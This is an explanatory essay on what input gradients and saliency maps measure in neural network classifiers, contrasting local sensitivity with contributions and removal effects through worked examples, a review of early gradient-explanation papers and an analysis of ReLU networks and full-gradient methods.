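# What an input gradient measures: local sensitivity versus evidence for a prediction

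## What an input gradient is, and the questions asked of it

An input gradient is the list of partial derivatives of a model's output with respect to every value in its input, taken at one particular input. For an image classifier, the list has one entry for each colour channel of each pixel, giving the rate at which the output would change if that value alone changed very slightly. Since the early 2010s, researchers have drawn these lists as pictures called saliency maps, and many have read the bright areas as the parts of the image that led a neural network to its decision. Others dispute that reading. The disagreement arises partly because people use the same picture to answer several different questions, while the gradient directly measures only how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input.

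### From class scores to gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d) and computes a score, or logit, for each class. S(x) denotes the score of the class under study. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Most classifiers then apply the softmax function, which turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The usual gradient explanation uses the score before softmax. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) defines it as the derivative of the logit.

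The partial derivative for one input value x_i is the change in the score divided by a small increase h in x_i, as h shrinks to zero and all other inputs stay fixed. Because this is a rate, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it a "normalized quantity". If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and one pixel has a partial derivative of 4, brightening that pixel by 0.001 raises the score by about 0.004. Brightening it by 0.5 may not raise the score by 2, since the slope may change along the way. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), which documents software for these methods, says the model would have to behave linearly overall for the derivative to be the amount that one more unit of x_i adds to the output, which is how people often want to read it.

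Small changes to many values at once simply add up. If ε_i is the change in x_i, then

S(x + ε) − S(x) ≈ (∂S/∂x₁)ε₁ + … + (∂S/∂x_d)ε_d,

and among all very small steps of a given length, the step along the gradient raises the score the most.

One could estimate all the partial derivatives by changing each input value slightly in turn and rerunning the model. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so this would take 150,529 runs, including one on the unchanged image. Backpropagation computes them all in one forward and one backward pass. Each unit in a network forms a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, so a small change in one input changes the unit's output at a rate equal to the weight times the slope of that function. The rates multiply along a chain of units, and if several chains lead from an input value to the score, their products add.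 The backward pass starts at the chosen score with a rate of 1 and works back layer by layer, reusing the totals from the layer above.

An input gradient is easy to compute by hand for a network with two hidden units. Let h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and let S = 3h₁ − h₂. At x = (1, 1), the forward pass gives h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1 and S = 5. In the backward pass, S changes at rate 3 with h₁ and at rate −1 with h₂. Both hidden units are active, so the rate for x₁ is 3·1 + (−1)·2 = 1 and the rate for x₂ is 3·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 4. The input gradient is therefore (1, 4). Training a network uses the same procedure but differentiates the error with respect to the weights, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the input varies.

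A saliency map usually discards the signs of the partial derivatives. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the absolute value of each derivative and kept the largest of the three colour channels for each pixel. Brightening the image at a bright spot on such a map may therefore raise or lower the score. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, left saliency maps out of their experiments because the absolute value hides whether a feature is evidence for or against the class.

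### Sensitivity, contribution and removal

Someone looking at a classifier's score for "dog" might ask how the score would change if one pixel were slightly brighter. This is a question about local sensitivity, and the answer is the partial derivative of the score with respect to that pixel, which doesn't depend on any other image.

They might instead ask how much this pixel contributes to the score. Measuring a contribution requires comparing the input with a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of the feature, such as a black image. Most methods of this kind also require the contributions to add up to the input's score minus the baseline's score, a property called completeness.

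Or they might ask what would happen if the pixel were gone. This removal effect is the model's original score minus its score when the pixel is replaced with its baseline value. Ancona and colleagues compute it with a baseline of zero, one input value at a time. An advantage of the removal effect is that it compares scores the model actually produced, but it is slow to compute for many features, and the resulting map depends on how many pixels are removed together. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of an image with grey squares, only the larger squares produced a map centred on the main subject.

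*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks for geoscience, points out that sensitivity has different units from contributions and removal effects, so it is a different kind of quantity. If a model predicts temperature from rainfall, its sensitivities are in degrees per millimetre, while its contributions and removal effects are in degrees.

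### A linear example

Take a model simple enough to do by hand:

f = 2x₁ + 0.1x₂ − 3x₃, at the input x = (0.1, 50, 0).

The score is 0.2 + 5 + 0 = 5.2.

| Input value | Partial derivative | Contribution (baseline zero) | Score after setting it to zero | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| x₂ = 50 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.2 | 5 |
| x₃ = 0 | −3 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 |

Ranking the inputs by gradient size puts x₃ first, then x₁, then x₂. But x₂ ranks first by contribution and accounts for nearly all of the 5.2 score, while x₃ contributes nothing. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures how much a small change in an input would change the score, and the contribution measures how much the input added to it.

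An input's removal effect equals its contribution here because the model is linear. Its slope is the same everywhere and no input alters the effect of another, so removing 50 units that each add 0.1 lowers the score by exactly 5. The two quantities can differ when a model multiplies its inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the example f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), where the score is 1. Setting either input to zero reduces the score to 0, so each input has a removal effect of 1 and the two effects sum to 2, twice the score. Two standard contribution methods with a zero baseline give each input one half. "Contribution" and "removal effect" therefore need separate names for a deep network, even when the baseline is the same.

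The gradient ranking in the example also depends on units. Suppose x₂ is a weight in grams and someone re-enters it in kilograms. The value falls from 50 to 0.05, the coefficient rises from 0.1 to 100, and the model's predictions do not change. The contribution of x₂ is still 100 × 0.05 = 5, but its partial derivative has gone from the smallest of the three to by far the largest. This is a serious problem for tables that mix ages, incomes and blood pressures, and a milder one for images, where all pixels share a scale. Changing the pixel range from 0–255 to 0–1 multiplies every partial derivative by 255, which does not change their ranking.

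Rescaling an input doesn't change its contribution, but changing the baseline does. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, point out that even for a linear model, "weight times value" is correct only if the baseline is zero. In general, the contribution is the weight times the difference from the baseline, w_i(x_i − b_i). If the baseline in the example is (0, 60, 1), as if these were average values, the score there is 3. The difference to explain is then 2.2, and the contributions are 0.2, −1 and 3. The input x₃ contributed nothing with a zero baseline but now contributes the most, because it is below its baseline value and its weight is negative. The gradient is (2, 0.1, −3) with either baseline.

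The effect is equally clear in a trained network. Mamalakis and colleagues trained one to estimate the underlying global mean temperature from a map of a single simulated year, and it gave 15.4°C for 2022. When they compared the 2022 map with an all-zero map, the contributions had to account for the full 15.4 degrees, and most of them fell between 55°S and 55°N. When they compared it with the average map for 1850–1880, the contributions had to account for only 1.3 degrees, and the Himalayas, which had hardly mattered before, became one of the most important regions. The network and input were the same, but the first calculation concerns why the estimate is not zero, and the second concerns why 2022 is warmer than 1850–1880.

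In images, the choice of baseline affects how much credit black pixels receive. On a scale where black is 0, a black pixel contributes nothing against a black baseline, however the model uses it, and replacing it with black changes nothing either. Yet in a photograph of a black camera on a white table, the blackness may be what identifies the object. Mamalakis and colleagues call this the "ignorant to zero input" issue. A white baseline would let those pixels receive credit. The gradient may also be large at a black pixel, but it measures only the rate at which the score would change as the pixel became lighter.

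An input of zero does not always represent black. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted an average image from their training images, so zero represented the average and a black pixel typically had a negative value. Anyone who multiplies gradient by input in such a network is using the average image as the baseline, perhaps without noticing.

### What is in dispute

Researchers agree on this arithmetic but disagree about which of these quantities should count as an explanation of a decision, and about how far the gradient can substitute for the others in real networks.

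Simonyan and colleagues gave the gradient its best-known reading as an explanation. They too began with a linear model, but they took the size of each weight as the importance of its pixel, and treated the gradient of a deep network as the weights of a linear model that fits it near one image. They expected the pixels with large gradients to lie on the object. *SmoothGrad* (2017), which proposes a way to make the gradient maps less noisy, says only that "one might hope" that the map highlights key regions. Calculus alone does not justify that hope, because the slope can be steep at an input value that added nothing to the output, as x₃ in the example shows. The expectation has to rest on how trained networks behave in practice.

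Others hold that explaining a decision requires measuring how much each feature contributed to it. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a car detector. The gradient relates to what would make an image more or less like a car, but they consider it more basic to ask what makes it a car. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, add that in practice a feature can matter a great deal and still have a tiny gradient once the score has levelled off.

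A third group regards sensitivity and contribution as answers to separate questions. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with two investments, one returning 1.05 times the money invested and the other 10 times. Someone with money still to invest should look at the partial derivatives, which are higher for the second investment. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributed $105,000 to the final capital and the second $10,000 (misprinted in the paper as $1,000). Ancona and colleagues think that people who ask for an explanation usually want the contribution, but *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* calls the two perspectives "equally valuable".

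Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, compared several explanation methods on a network trained to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that meteorologists use as a standard example of chaos. The signed gradient scores had almost no correlation with those from gradient times input and related methods (between −0.08 and 0.02). When they ignored the signs, the correlation rose to at most 0.35. The network has only three inputs and predicts quantities instead of classes, so these figures do not carry over to photographs, but they show that one kind of score cannot in general be treated as a rough version of the other.

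Inconsistent vocabulary makes the dispute harder to follow. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a "local" attribution and contributions "global". *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) uses the same terms and recommends comparing the two kinds separately. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) reverses the terms. For a linear model, it calls the bare coefficient "global", because the coefficient is the same for every input, and the coefficient times the input "local". Some papers use one word for both quantities. *Interpreting Cosmological Information from Neural Networks in the Hydrodynamic Universe* (2025) lists saliency maps among methods that calculate the "contribution" of each pixel, and then defines them by the response to small changes.

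Some researchers still favor the gradient, and their newest argument is that it is useful. In *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026) consider f = x₁ − x₂ at (1, −1), where the score is 2. Against a baseline of zero, each input contributes 1, giving contributions of (1, 1). Moving the input in the direction (1, 1), however, leaves the score unchanged because the two changes cancel. Moving it in the direction of the gradient, (1, −1), changes the score. This is a strong reason to prefer the gradient for a scientist who wants to know which ocean pattern would bring on or prevent an El Niño. But contributions are not meant to show which way to move the inputs, and Hui and colleagues grant that they correctly describe what each input added.

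## The original proposals to explain decisions by gradients

The idea of explaining a decision by a gradient grew out of an older use of derivatives to find inputs that a trained network could do without. Koyamada, Koyama and colleagues (2014), in *Principal Sensitivity Analysis*, trace this use to Zurada and colleagues, who in 1994 used derivatives to identify unimportant inputs and delete them. Over the next twenty years, researchers moved from asking which inputs matter to a model in general to asking which mattered in a single decision, but they still computed much the same quantity.

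### Sensitivity maps for whole datasets

In an early example from brain imaging, *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps*, Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) trained a network on 64 PET scans of eight people to predict from each scan how often the person was moving their eyes. They defined the saliency of a voxel, a small cube of the scanned volume, as the change in the network's training error when the voxel is removed. Measuring this with retraining would have meant retraining the network once for each of 34,863 voxels. They left out the retraining and estimated the change in error from derivatives of the error, multiplied by the size of the change that removal makes. The resulting map was almost identical to one made by actually removing each voxel, again without retraining. The largest salient region was in the visual cortex.

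This early work used the derivative to approximate the effect of a removal, and the researchers checked the approximation against the actual effect. They measured that effect on the error over all the training data rather than on the output for one scan.

Kjems, Hansen and colleagues (2002), in *The Quantitative Evaluation of Functional Neuroimaging Experiments*, dropped the link to removal and proposed a "sensitivity map" as a general way to see what a statistical model had picked up from brain scans. In the notation of Koyamada and colleagues, the value for input i is

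s_i = average over the dataset of (∂f/∂x_i)²,

where f can be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a class. Kjems and colleagues averaged the squares within each class, using that class's own log probability, and then averaged over the classes.

They squared the derivatives because derivatives with opposite signs cancel when averaged. Rasmussen, Schmah and colleagues (2012), in *Visualization of Nonlinear Classification Models in Neuroimaging*, set up a task where cancellation was bound to happen. Six people saw a flickering checkerboard on the left half of a screen, on the right half, on both or on neither, and the classifier had to separate the one-sided cases from the other two. More activity in the area that responds to the left checkerboard should make a "neither" scan look more one-sided and a "right" scan look less so. If the derivative is 2 in half the scans and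 −2 in the other half, the average derivative is 0, which suggests that the area is irrelevant, but the average squared derivative is 4.

Squaring the gradients removes their signs, so strokes that count for a digit look the same as strokes that count against it. Koyamada and colleagues trained a network on noisy copies of ten simple digit shapes and recovered the signs by looking for the combination of pixels to which the output was most sensitive. For the digit 1, the two strokes on the right had the opposite sign to all the others.

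Koyamada and colleagues call the older map "an intuitive measure for the degree of importance" that a classifier attaches to each input. This description is easy to defend for a whole dataset. In a linear model, the amount that the term w_i x_i varies across cases is proportional to the size of w_i and to how much x_i varies. If all inputs vary equally, an input with twice the weight moves the score twice as much. In the linear example of the previous section, x₃ had the largest weight but contributed nothing because its value was zero in that case. Over many cases its value would usually be nonzero, and its large weight would matter. This defence depends on averaging over cases, so it doesn't apply to a map made for a single case.

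### The gradient as an explanation of one decision

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, wanted such a map. They thought decision trees were the only existing classifiers that could explain why a particular case received its label. Methods that select features for a whole dataset could not, which the paper illustrated with points inside and outside a triangle. Both coordinates matter equally over the whole dataset, but near two of the sides the classification depends almost entirely on one coordinate. Both coordinates matter only near the third side and the corners.

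Their "explanation vector" for a case x₀ is the gradient, at x₀, of the probability that the correct label is something other than the one the classifier chose. A positive entry means that increasing the feature makes the chosen label less likely. With two classes they simply use the gradient of p(x), the probability of the positive class:

η(x₀) = ∇p(x) at x = x₀.

"How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions" uses the gradient of a probability, whereas Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the class score. The sign of each entry in the gradient gives the direction of the effect, and the absolute value gives its strength.

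For classifiers that do not output a probability, Baehrens and colleagues built a smooth substitute that needs only the classifier's labels. They had the classifier label a set of points, then estimated the probability of a class at x as the share of nearby points with that label, giving closer points more weight. They chose the size of this neighborhood so that the substitute agreed with the classifier's labels as often as possible. The method therefore works with any classifier, and it requires no baseline.

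The method's appeal is clearest in an example with handwritten digits. A support vector machine, a classifier that computes a score but not a probability, learned to tell 2s from 8s using 100 small images. For one of the 2s, the explanation vector marked the missing strokes that would have turned it into an 8. Baehrens and colleagues concluded that the classifier called it a 2 "because of the lack of those parts". This is a sensible explanation of why the classifier chose 2 and not 8. Measuring contributions against a blank page would miss the absent strokes, just as a black baseline assigns no contribution to black pixels. Measuring them against an 8 could reveal the strokes, but someone would have to choose which 8 to use.

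The paper says of another 2 that the vector shows how to edit the image into an 8, "that is, exactly which parts of the digit were important for the classification result". With "that is", the paper moves from sensitivity to importance without acknowledging the step. The vector describes changes to the current image. But the parts that were important for the result should also include existing ink that makes the 2 unmistakable, and the gradient may be small there if slightly more or less ink would make no difference.

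The gradients were only partly reliable as instructions for editing a digit. To show what the gradient vectors meant, Baehrens and colleagues took equal steps along each one, without recomputing it, and drew the resulting digits. Some 8s never turned into 2s, and several of the 2s in the test set did not lead directly to 8s.

In the conclusion of the 2009 preprint, Baehrens and colleagues describe the method more carefully: the gradients show which way a case would have to shift for the classifier to label it differently. On that description, the vector explains a decision by indicating, at least to a first approximation, what would have changed it.

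### Mutagenic molecules

The strongest evidence for the method comes from chemistry. Baehrens and colleagues trained a Gaussian process classifier, a model that outputs probabilities, to predict whether a compound causes mutations in DNA. They used laboratory results for 2,000 compounds to train the model and for another 4,512 to test it. Its only inputs were the number of times each of 142 molecular substructures occurred in a compound. The model performed well, giving a mutagenic compound a higher probability than a harmless one about 84% of the time.

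Chemists already knew that certain substructures, called toxicophores, tend to make a molecule mutagenic, and that others, called detoxicophores, counteract some of them. The model was not given this knowledge. Baehrens and colleagues computed the gradient for every test compound, averaged it for each substructure, and ranked the 142 substructures by that average, from most positive to most negative.

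| Substructures | Result in the ranking of 142 |
|---|---|
| Nine of the ten known toxicophores | Near the top, mean rank 19 |
| The tenth, aromatic nitrosamine | Rank 81 |
| All five known detoxicophores | Mean rank 138 |

The lowest mean rank that five features could have is 140, so the detoxicophores ranked almost as low as possible. Aromatic nitrosamine was the one exception among the toxicophores because very few compounds in the data contained it, so the model had little chance to learn about it. Baehrens and colleagues argue that someone who did not already know the chemistry could have discovered it from the gradients.

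The gradients also revealed an exception that an average over all compounds would hide. Epoxides, a group of toxicophores, generally make molecules mutagenic, but they don't have this effect on steroids, as Glatt and colleagues reported in 1983. Among compounds containing epoxides, almost all the non-steroids had positive gradients for the epoxide feature, while almost all the steroids had gradients just below zero. The gradients showed signs of a similar but weaker effect for another toxicophore, aliphatic nitrosamine. As far as Baehrens and colleagues knew, nobody had discussed this effect in the pharmaceutical literature.

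This is a real success, and the researchers avoided the problem of units by rescaling every feature to the same variance. But the knowledge they recovered is about the effect of adding a substructure to a molecule, which is what drug designers ask about when they modify a compound. The average gradient for epoxides covers all 4,512 test compounds, including those that contain no epoxide. A molecule without an epoxide may well have a large positive gradient for epoxides. A chemist would then be right not to add one, but an epoxide cannot be the reason the model classifies that molecule as mutagenic.

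Even when the gradient is used only to estimate how a prediction would change, it involves some extrapolation, because it measures the effect of very small changes, while a molecule can only gain or lose whole substructures, such as an epoxide. The agreement with chemistry suggests that the gradients predicted the effects of these larger changes fairly well on average, though it doesn't show that they did so for each compound.

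For steroids, Baehrens and colleagues also infer from the small gradients that the presence of the toxicophore is irrelevant to the molecule's toxicity. But all the gradients are also small when a model is almost certain that a compound is harmless, because the predicted probability of toxicity is then close to zero and hardly moves whatever feature one changes. There are still two reasons to accept their interpretation for epoxides. The gradients were slightly negative, whereas near-certainty alone would shrink a positive gradient without changing its sign, and independent laboratory work had also found steroids immune to the toxic effect of epoxides. Both kinds of evidence are weaker for aliphatic nitrosamine.

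### The centre of a cluster

Baehrens and colleagues themselves describe a case in which the gradient fails to explain a prediction. Three clusters of points lie side by side along a horizontal axis x₁. The middle cluster belongs to one class and the outer two to another, and the vertical coordinate x₂ does not affect the class. The probability of the middle cluster's class peaks at the cluster's centre, so the explanation vector there contains only zeros.

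Suppose the probability of the middle class is p = exp(−x₁²), which has the same shape. At x₁ = 0.5, p is about 0.78 and its derivative with respect to x₁ is about −0.78, which correctly marks x₁ as the feature that matters. At x₁ = 0, where the model is most certain, p is 1 and both derivatives are 0, so the gradient does not distinguish x₁ from x₂, even though p depends only on x₁.

As a remedy, Baehrens and colleagues suggest using second derivatives, which measure how the slope changes and form a table called the Hessian matrix. They look for the direction in which the probability of being outside the class, 1 − p, curves upwards most steeply. This direction is the eigenvector of its Hessian with the largest eigenvalue. In the example, the only nonzero entry in the Hessian of 1 − p at the centre is a 2 for x₁, so the direction is x₁. This recovers the relevant feature but gives no sign,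 since moving either left or right leads out of the class.

If the probability is completely flat around the point, the second derivatives are zero too and don't help. Baehrens and colleagues then use their smooth substitute and widen the area over which it counts neighbours, so that the edge of the class affects points further inside it. The preprint's appendix tries this on a support vector machine. The width that matched the machine's labels best gave zero vectors in the interior of each class. A larger width gave vectors pointing to the other class, which Baehrens and colleagues thought might be more useful in practice, although it followed the machine less closely. With a still larger width, some of the vectors pointed the wrong way. The user therefore has to choose between a faithful explanation that is blank and an informative one that describes a smoother model than the one that made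 the decision.

The substitute may also fail to show what a model relied on. Baehrens and colleagues acknowledge that it gives the same explanation for any two classifiers that agree on all the labels. If one classifier used the shape of a digit and the other used an accidental mark that always accompanies that shape, their explanation vectors would be identical. Gradients taken directly from a model's own probabilities do not have this particular problem.

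### From linear weights to saliency maps

Simonyan and colleagues brought the gradient to photographs, with a network trained on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. Their argument starts from a linear score S(I) = w·I + b, where I is the image as a list of pixel values, and from the claim that the size of each weight "defines the importance" of its pixel. A deep network has no single set of weights on its pixels, so they replace the score near the given image I₀ with its first-order Taylor expansion, the linear function that has the same value and slope there:

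S(I) ≈ S(I₀) + w·(I − I₀) = w·I + b,

where w is now the input gradient at I₀ and b = S(I₀) − w·I₀. To make the saliency map steadier, Simonyan and colleagues computed it for ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image and averaged the results.

The calculus in this argument is sound, and in a ReLU network the linear approximation is exact within some region around the image. The step from sensitivity to importance comes earlier, with the assumption that the size of a weight in a linear model measures importance. The Taylor expansion then extends that assumption to the deep network.

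Suppose the score is S = x₁² + 3x₂ and the input is (2, 0), so S = 4. The gradient there is (4, 3), and the linear approximation is 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 4. The saliencies of 4 and 3 make the two inputs look almost equally important, but x₂ is zero and added nothing to the score. Recovering the score from the approximation also requires the input values and the constant −4, which the saliency map doesn't show.

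The paper gives two interpretations of the map. It introduces the method as a way to rank pixels by "their influence on the score" of the image. After the derivation, it offers "another interpretation", in which the size of the derivative shows which pixels "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most".

The later reading follows directly from the mathematics. If a pixel has a slope of 4, a change of about 0.25 raises the score by 1. A pixel with a slope of 0.5 would need a change of about 2, which is more than the full range from black to white on a 0-to-1 scale. In the earlier reading, "influence" can mean either the effect a pixel would have if someone changed it or the effect it had on the score the model actually gave. With the first meaning, the two readings agree. The map would explain the decision only with the second meaning, which the derivation does not support.

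Simonyan and colleagues expect large derivatives to lie on the object, and there is a reasonable case for this, although they don't spell it out. In the training images of a class, the object is always present while the background varies, so a network that has learned the class well should respond to changes in the object but not to changes in the background. The argument is weaker when the background also helps identify the class, as water does for boats.

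### Finding the object

To test this expectation, Simonyan and colleagues entered their maps in the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet competition. They had trained their network only on image labels, without boxes. Entrants had up to five guesses per image to name the object and draw a box around it.

To draw the box, Simonyan and colleagues took the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency as samples of the object's colours and the 30% with the lowest saliency as samples of the background's colours. A segmentation program called GraphCut then used these colours to divide the whole image into object and background, and the box enclosed the largest connected piece of object. They explain that they segmented the image, instead of drawing the box around the bright part of the map, because the map "might capture only the most discriminative part of an object", perhaps the head of an animal.

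| Entry | Training | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Winner, 2013 | Labels and boxes | 29.9% |
| Saliency maps with GraphCut, 2013 | Labels only | 46.4% |
| Simonyan and colleagues' team, 2012 | Fully supervised | 50.0% |

The winning system, described in *Integrated Recognition, Localization and Detection* (2013), learned to predict object boundaries directly. According to ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013*, it and the saliency maps were the only two entries in the task.

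An error rate of 46.4% is a good result for a by-product of a classifier. An image also counts as an error if none of the five guesses names the right object, which happened on 17.7% of images with Simonyan and colleagues' network. If the entry took its guesses from this network, the box was right for about 65% of the images in which the network recognised the object. The comparison with 2012 is harder to interpret because the older system used hand-designed image features, so some of the improvement may come from recognising objects better rather than from better boxes.

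The result shows that large gradients fall on or near the object often enough to give a segmentation program a useful start. Simonyan and colleagues did not report how well the program would have done from a cruder start, such as the middle of every picture, so it is unclear how much the program itself contributed to the result.

Finding the object also doesn't show that the model relied on those pixels. For example, a picture of 100 pixels might show a dark boat covering 10 pixels of brightness 0.1 and bright water covering 90 pixels of brightness 0.8. If a linear classifier gives each boat pixel a weight of 1 and each water pixel a weight of 0.1, the boat is ten times as bright as the water on the saliency map, and a box around the bright part fits the boat perfectly. But the boat contributes only 1 to the score of 8.2 and the water contributes 7.2, so blacking out the boat lowers the score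 much less than blacking out the water.

The test can also mislead in the other direction. If a network recognises boats mainly by the water, an accurate map of what it relies on would highlight the water and do badly at drawing boxes around boats. A map that highlighted any prominent object would do well, even if the network didn't rely on that object. The competition compared the maps with boxes drawn by people, which carry no information about the network. A reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2017) similarly objected to a later saliency method's evaluation because localisation measures saliency only indirectly.

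To find out whether a model relies on certain pixels, one has to change them and run the model again. Zeiler and Fergus (2014) did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* by covering parts of an image and recording how the classifier's output changed. Simonyan and colleagues, working at about the same time, did not check their maps this way, though later researchers did.

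## What the gradient gives exactly in a ReLU network

The gradient is easier to justify in ReLU networks, because Simonyan and colleagues' linear approximation is exact in some region around almost any image. Within that region, the score equals the dot product of the gradient and the image, plus a constant, so the gradient gives the exact effect of any change to the image.

### From on and off units to a linear function

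Let z be the number that enters a unit's ReLU: the weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a bias, a constant that training sets. The unit is on if z is positive and off if z is negative. For a particular image x, one can therefore replace each ReLU with multiplication by 1 or 0 and get the same output. Let D₁ and D₂ be diagonal matrices holding these ones and zeros for a network with two hidden layers. Its score is

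f(x) = v·D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + c,

where W₁, W₂ and v are the weights of successive layers and b₁, b₂ and c are their biases. Multiplying out the brackets separates the part that contains x from the part that doesn't:

f(x) = w(x)·x + b(x),

where w(x) = vD₂W₂D₁W₁ and b(x) = vD₂W₂D₁b₁ + vD₂b₂ + c. Deeper networks only add more factors.

Both w and b depend on the image only through the pattern of ones and zeros. Unless some z is exactly zero, which is extremely rare, a small enough change to the image leaves every unit on the same side of zero. Then w and b stay fixed, so the derivative of the score with respect to the image, which is the input gradient, is w(x).

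All the images that share an on/off pattern form a linear region. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that this region is convex with flat sides. Within it, each z is a linear function of the pixels, so each unit's on/off state corresponds to a linear inequality in the pixels, and the region is the set of images that satisfy all these inequalities. If two images lie in the region, it also contains every image on the straight line between them, and the difference between their scores is exactly the gradient times the difference in their pixels, however far apart they are.

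### A network with two hidden units

A small network is enough to show what this does and doesn't settle. Let

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), f = 3h₁ − 2h₂ + 0.5,

and take the input (1, 2). The first unit has z = 3 and is on. The second has z = −1 and is off. The score is 3·3 + 0.5 = 9.5. With h₂ off, the network reduces to

f = 3(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.5 = 6x₁ + 3x₂ − 2.5,

so the gradient is (6, 3). Multiplying it by the input gives 6 for x₁ and 6 for x₂, and adding the constant −2.5 gives 9.5 again.

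Setting x₁ to zero leaves h₁ on and h₂ off, so the linear formula still holds and the score falls by 6, to 3.5. The formula predicts that setting x₂ to zero will lower the score by 3 × 2 = 6, but the score falls by 8, to 1.5, because h₂ switches on once x₂ drops below 1. The score falls by 3 as x₂ goes from 2 to 1, then by 5 as x₂ goes from 1 to 0.

| | x₁ = 1 | x₂ = 2 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
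| Partial derivative | 6 | 3 | x₁ first |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| Removal effect | 6 | 8 | x₂ first |

In the purely linear example at the start, the contribution and the removal effect were equal. Here, crossing a single region boundary makes them differ, even though the linear formula is exact at the input itself.

The gradient also changes abruptly at the boundary, although the score is continuous there. At (1, 1.1) the score is 6.8 and the gradient is (6, 3). At (1, 0.9) the score is 6 and the gradient is (4, 5). The input with the larger derivative therefore changes from the first to the second, though each gradient is correct for its own region.

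### A constant that belongs to no pixel

The constant −2.5 is awkward for anyone who wants to explain the score by its pixels. In a linear classifier the constant is the same for every image, so leaving it out does little harm when comparing images. In a ReLU network it varies with the on/off pattern. The two-unit network has four regions, each with its own linear function:

| Units that are on | Score |
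|---|---|
| h₁ only | 6x₁ + 3x₂ − 2.5 |
| h₁ and h₂ | 4x₁ + 5x₂ − 2.5 |
| h₂ only | −2x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.5 |

The constant is 3 lower when h₁ is on, because h₁ has a bias of −1 and an output weight of 3. Whether h₁ is on depends on x₁ and x₂ together, and the formula does not determine how to divide the −3 between them.

Gradient times input does not give a complete set of contributions here. The score at the baseline (0, 0) is 0.5, so complete contributions would add up to 9, but gradient times input adds up to 12. The totals differ because the formula with −2.5 describes the region around (1, 2), and the baseline lies outside that region.

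The constant also depends on where zero lies on the input scale. Suppose we subtract 1 from both inputs and adjust the first layer so that the network computes the same scores. The input becomes (0, 1) and the formula becomes 6u₁ + 3u₂ + 6.5. The gradient is still (6, 3), but gradient times input is now (0, 3) and the constant has risen from −2.5 to 6.5. Subtracting an average image, as Simonyan and colleagues did, moves credit between the pixels and the constant in the same way.

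Sometimes the constant accounts for the whole score. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, discuss the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. The score is 1, but the ReLU is off, so the gradient is 0 and b(x) is 1. Their remedy is to keep the constant and break it down by unit. For each bias in the network, they multiply the bias by the derivative of the score with respect to it. These products add up to b(x), so that

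f(x) = x·∇f(x) + Σ bias × ∂f/∂bias.

Srinivas and Fleuret call the input gradient and the bias terms together the full-gradient of the network. In the two-unit network, the bias terms are −3 for h₁, 0 for h₂ and 0.5 for the output, which sum to −2.5.

The bias terms can be large. Many image networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values using averages collected during training, and those averages act as additional biases. Srinivas and Fleuret found that these additional biases are often much larger than the ordinary ones. A map of the input gradient leaves out all the biases, so it can stay the same even when the decision changes. For example, adding 100 to the output bias for "dog" would make most classifiers label almost everything a dog without changing the gradient of the dog score.

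In a convolutional network, each unit responds to a patch of the image, so one can draw each layer's bias terms as a picture. Srinivas and Fleuret think these pictures show the importance of groups of pixels, such as a bicycle wheel, which no single pixel would reveal. Their FullGrad map combines these pictures with gradient times input into one image. To do so, it takes absolute values, rescales each picture and enlarges the coarser ones, so the parts no longer add up to the score. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of these methods, points out that FullGrad also omits the bias terms of the fully connected layers.

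FullGrad did better than the plain gradient when Srinivas and Fleuret tested maps by removing pixels. On a different task, turning an 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, a version that kept the signs and skipped the rescaling did better than FullGrad. The results therefore depend heavily on the processing and are weak evidence about the exact formula behind it. The formula also doesn't resolve the original difficulty, because a bias term belongs to a unit and doesn't show which pixels in the patch activated that unit.

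### Why one number per pixel is not enough

Srinivas and Fleuret also argue that no map with one number per pixel can have both of two properties that the full-gradient has. The first, "weak dependence", means that within a linear region the map depends only on the region's weights and constant, so it is the same for every image in the region, as the gradient is. The second is a version of completeness, looser than the usual one, which requires that the score can be computed from the map and the image.

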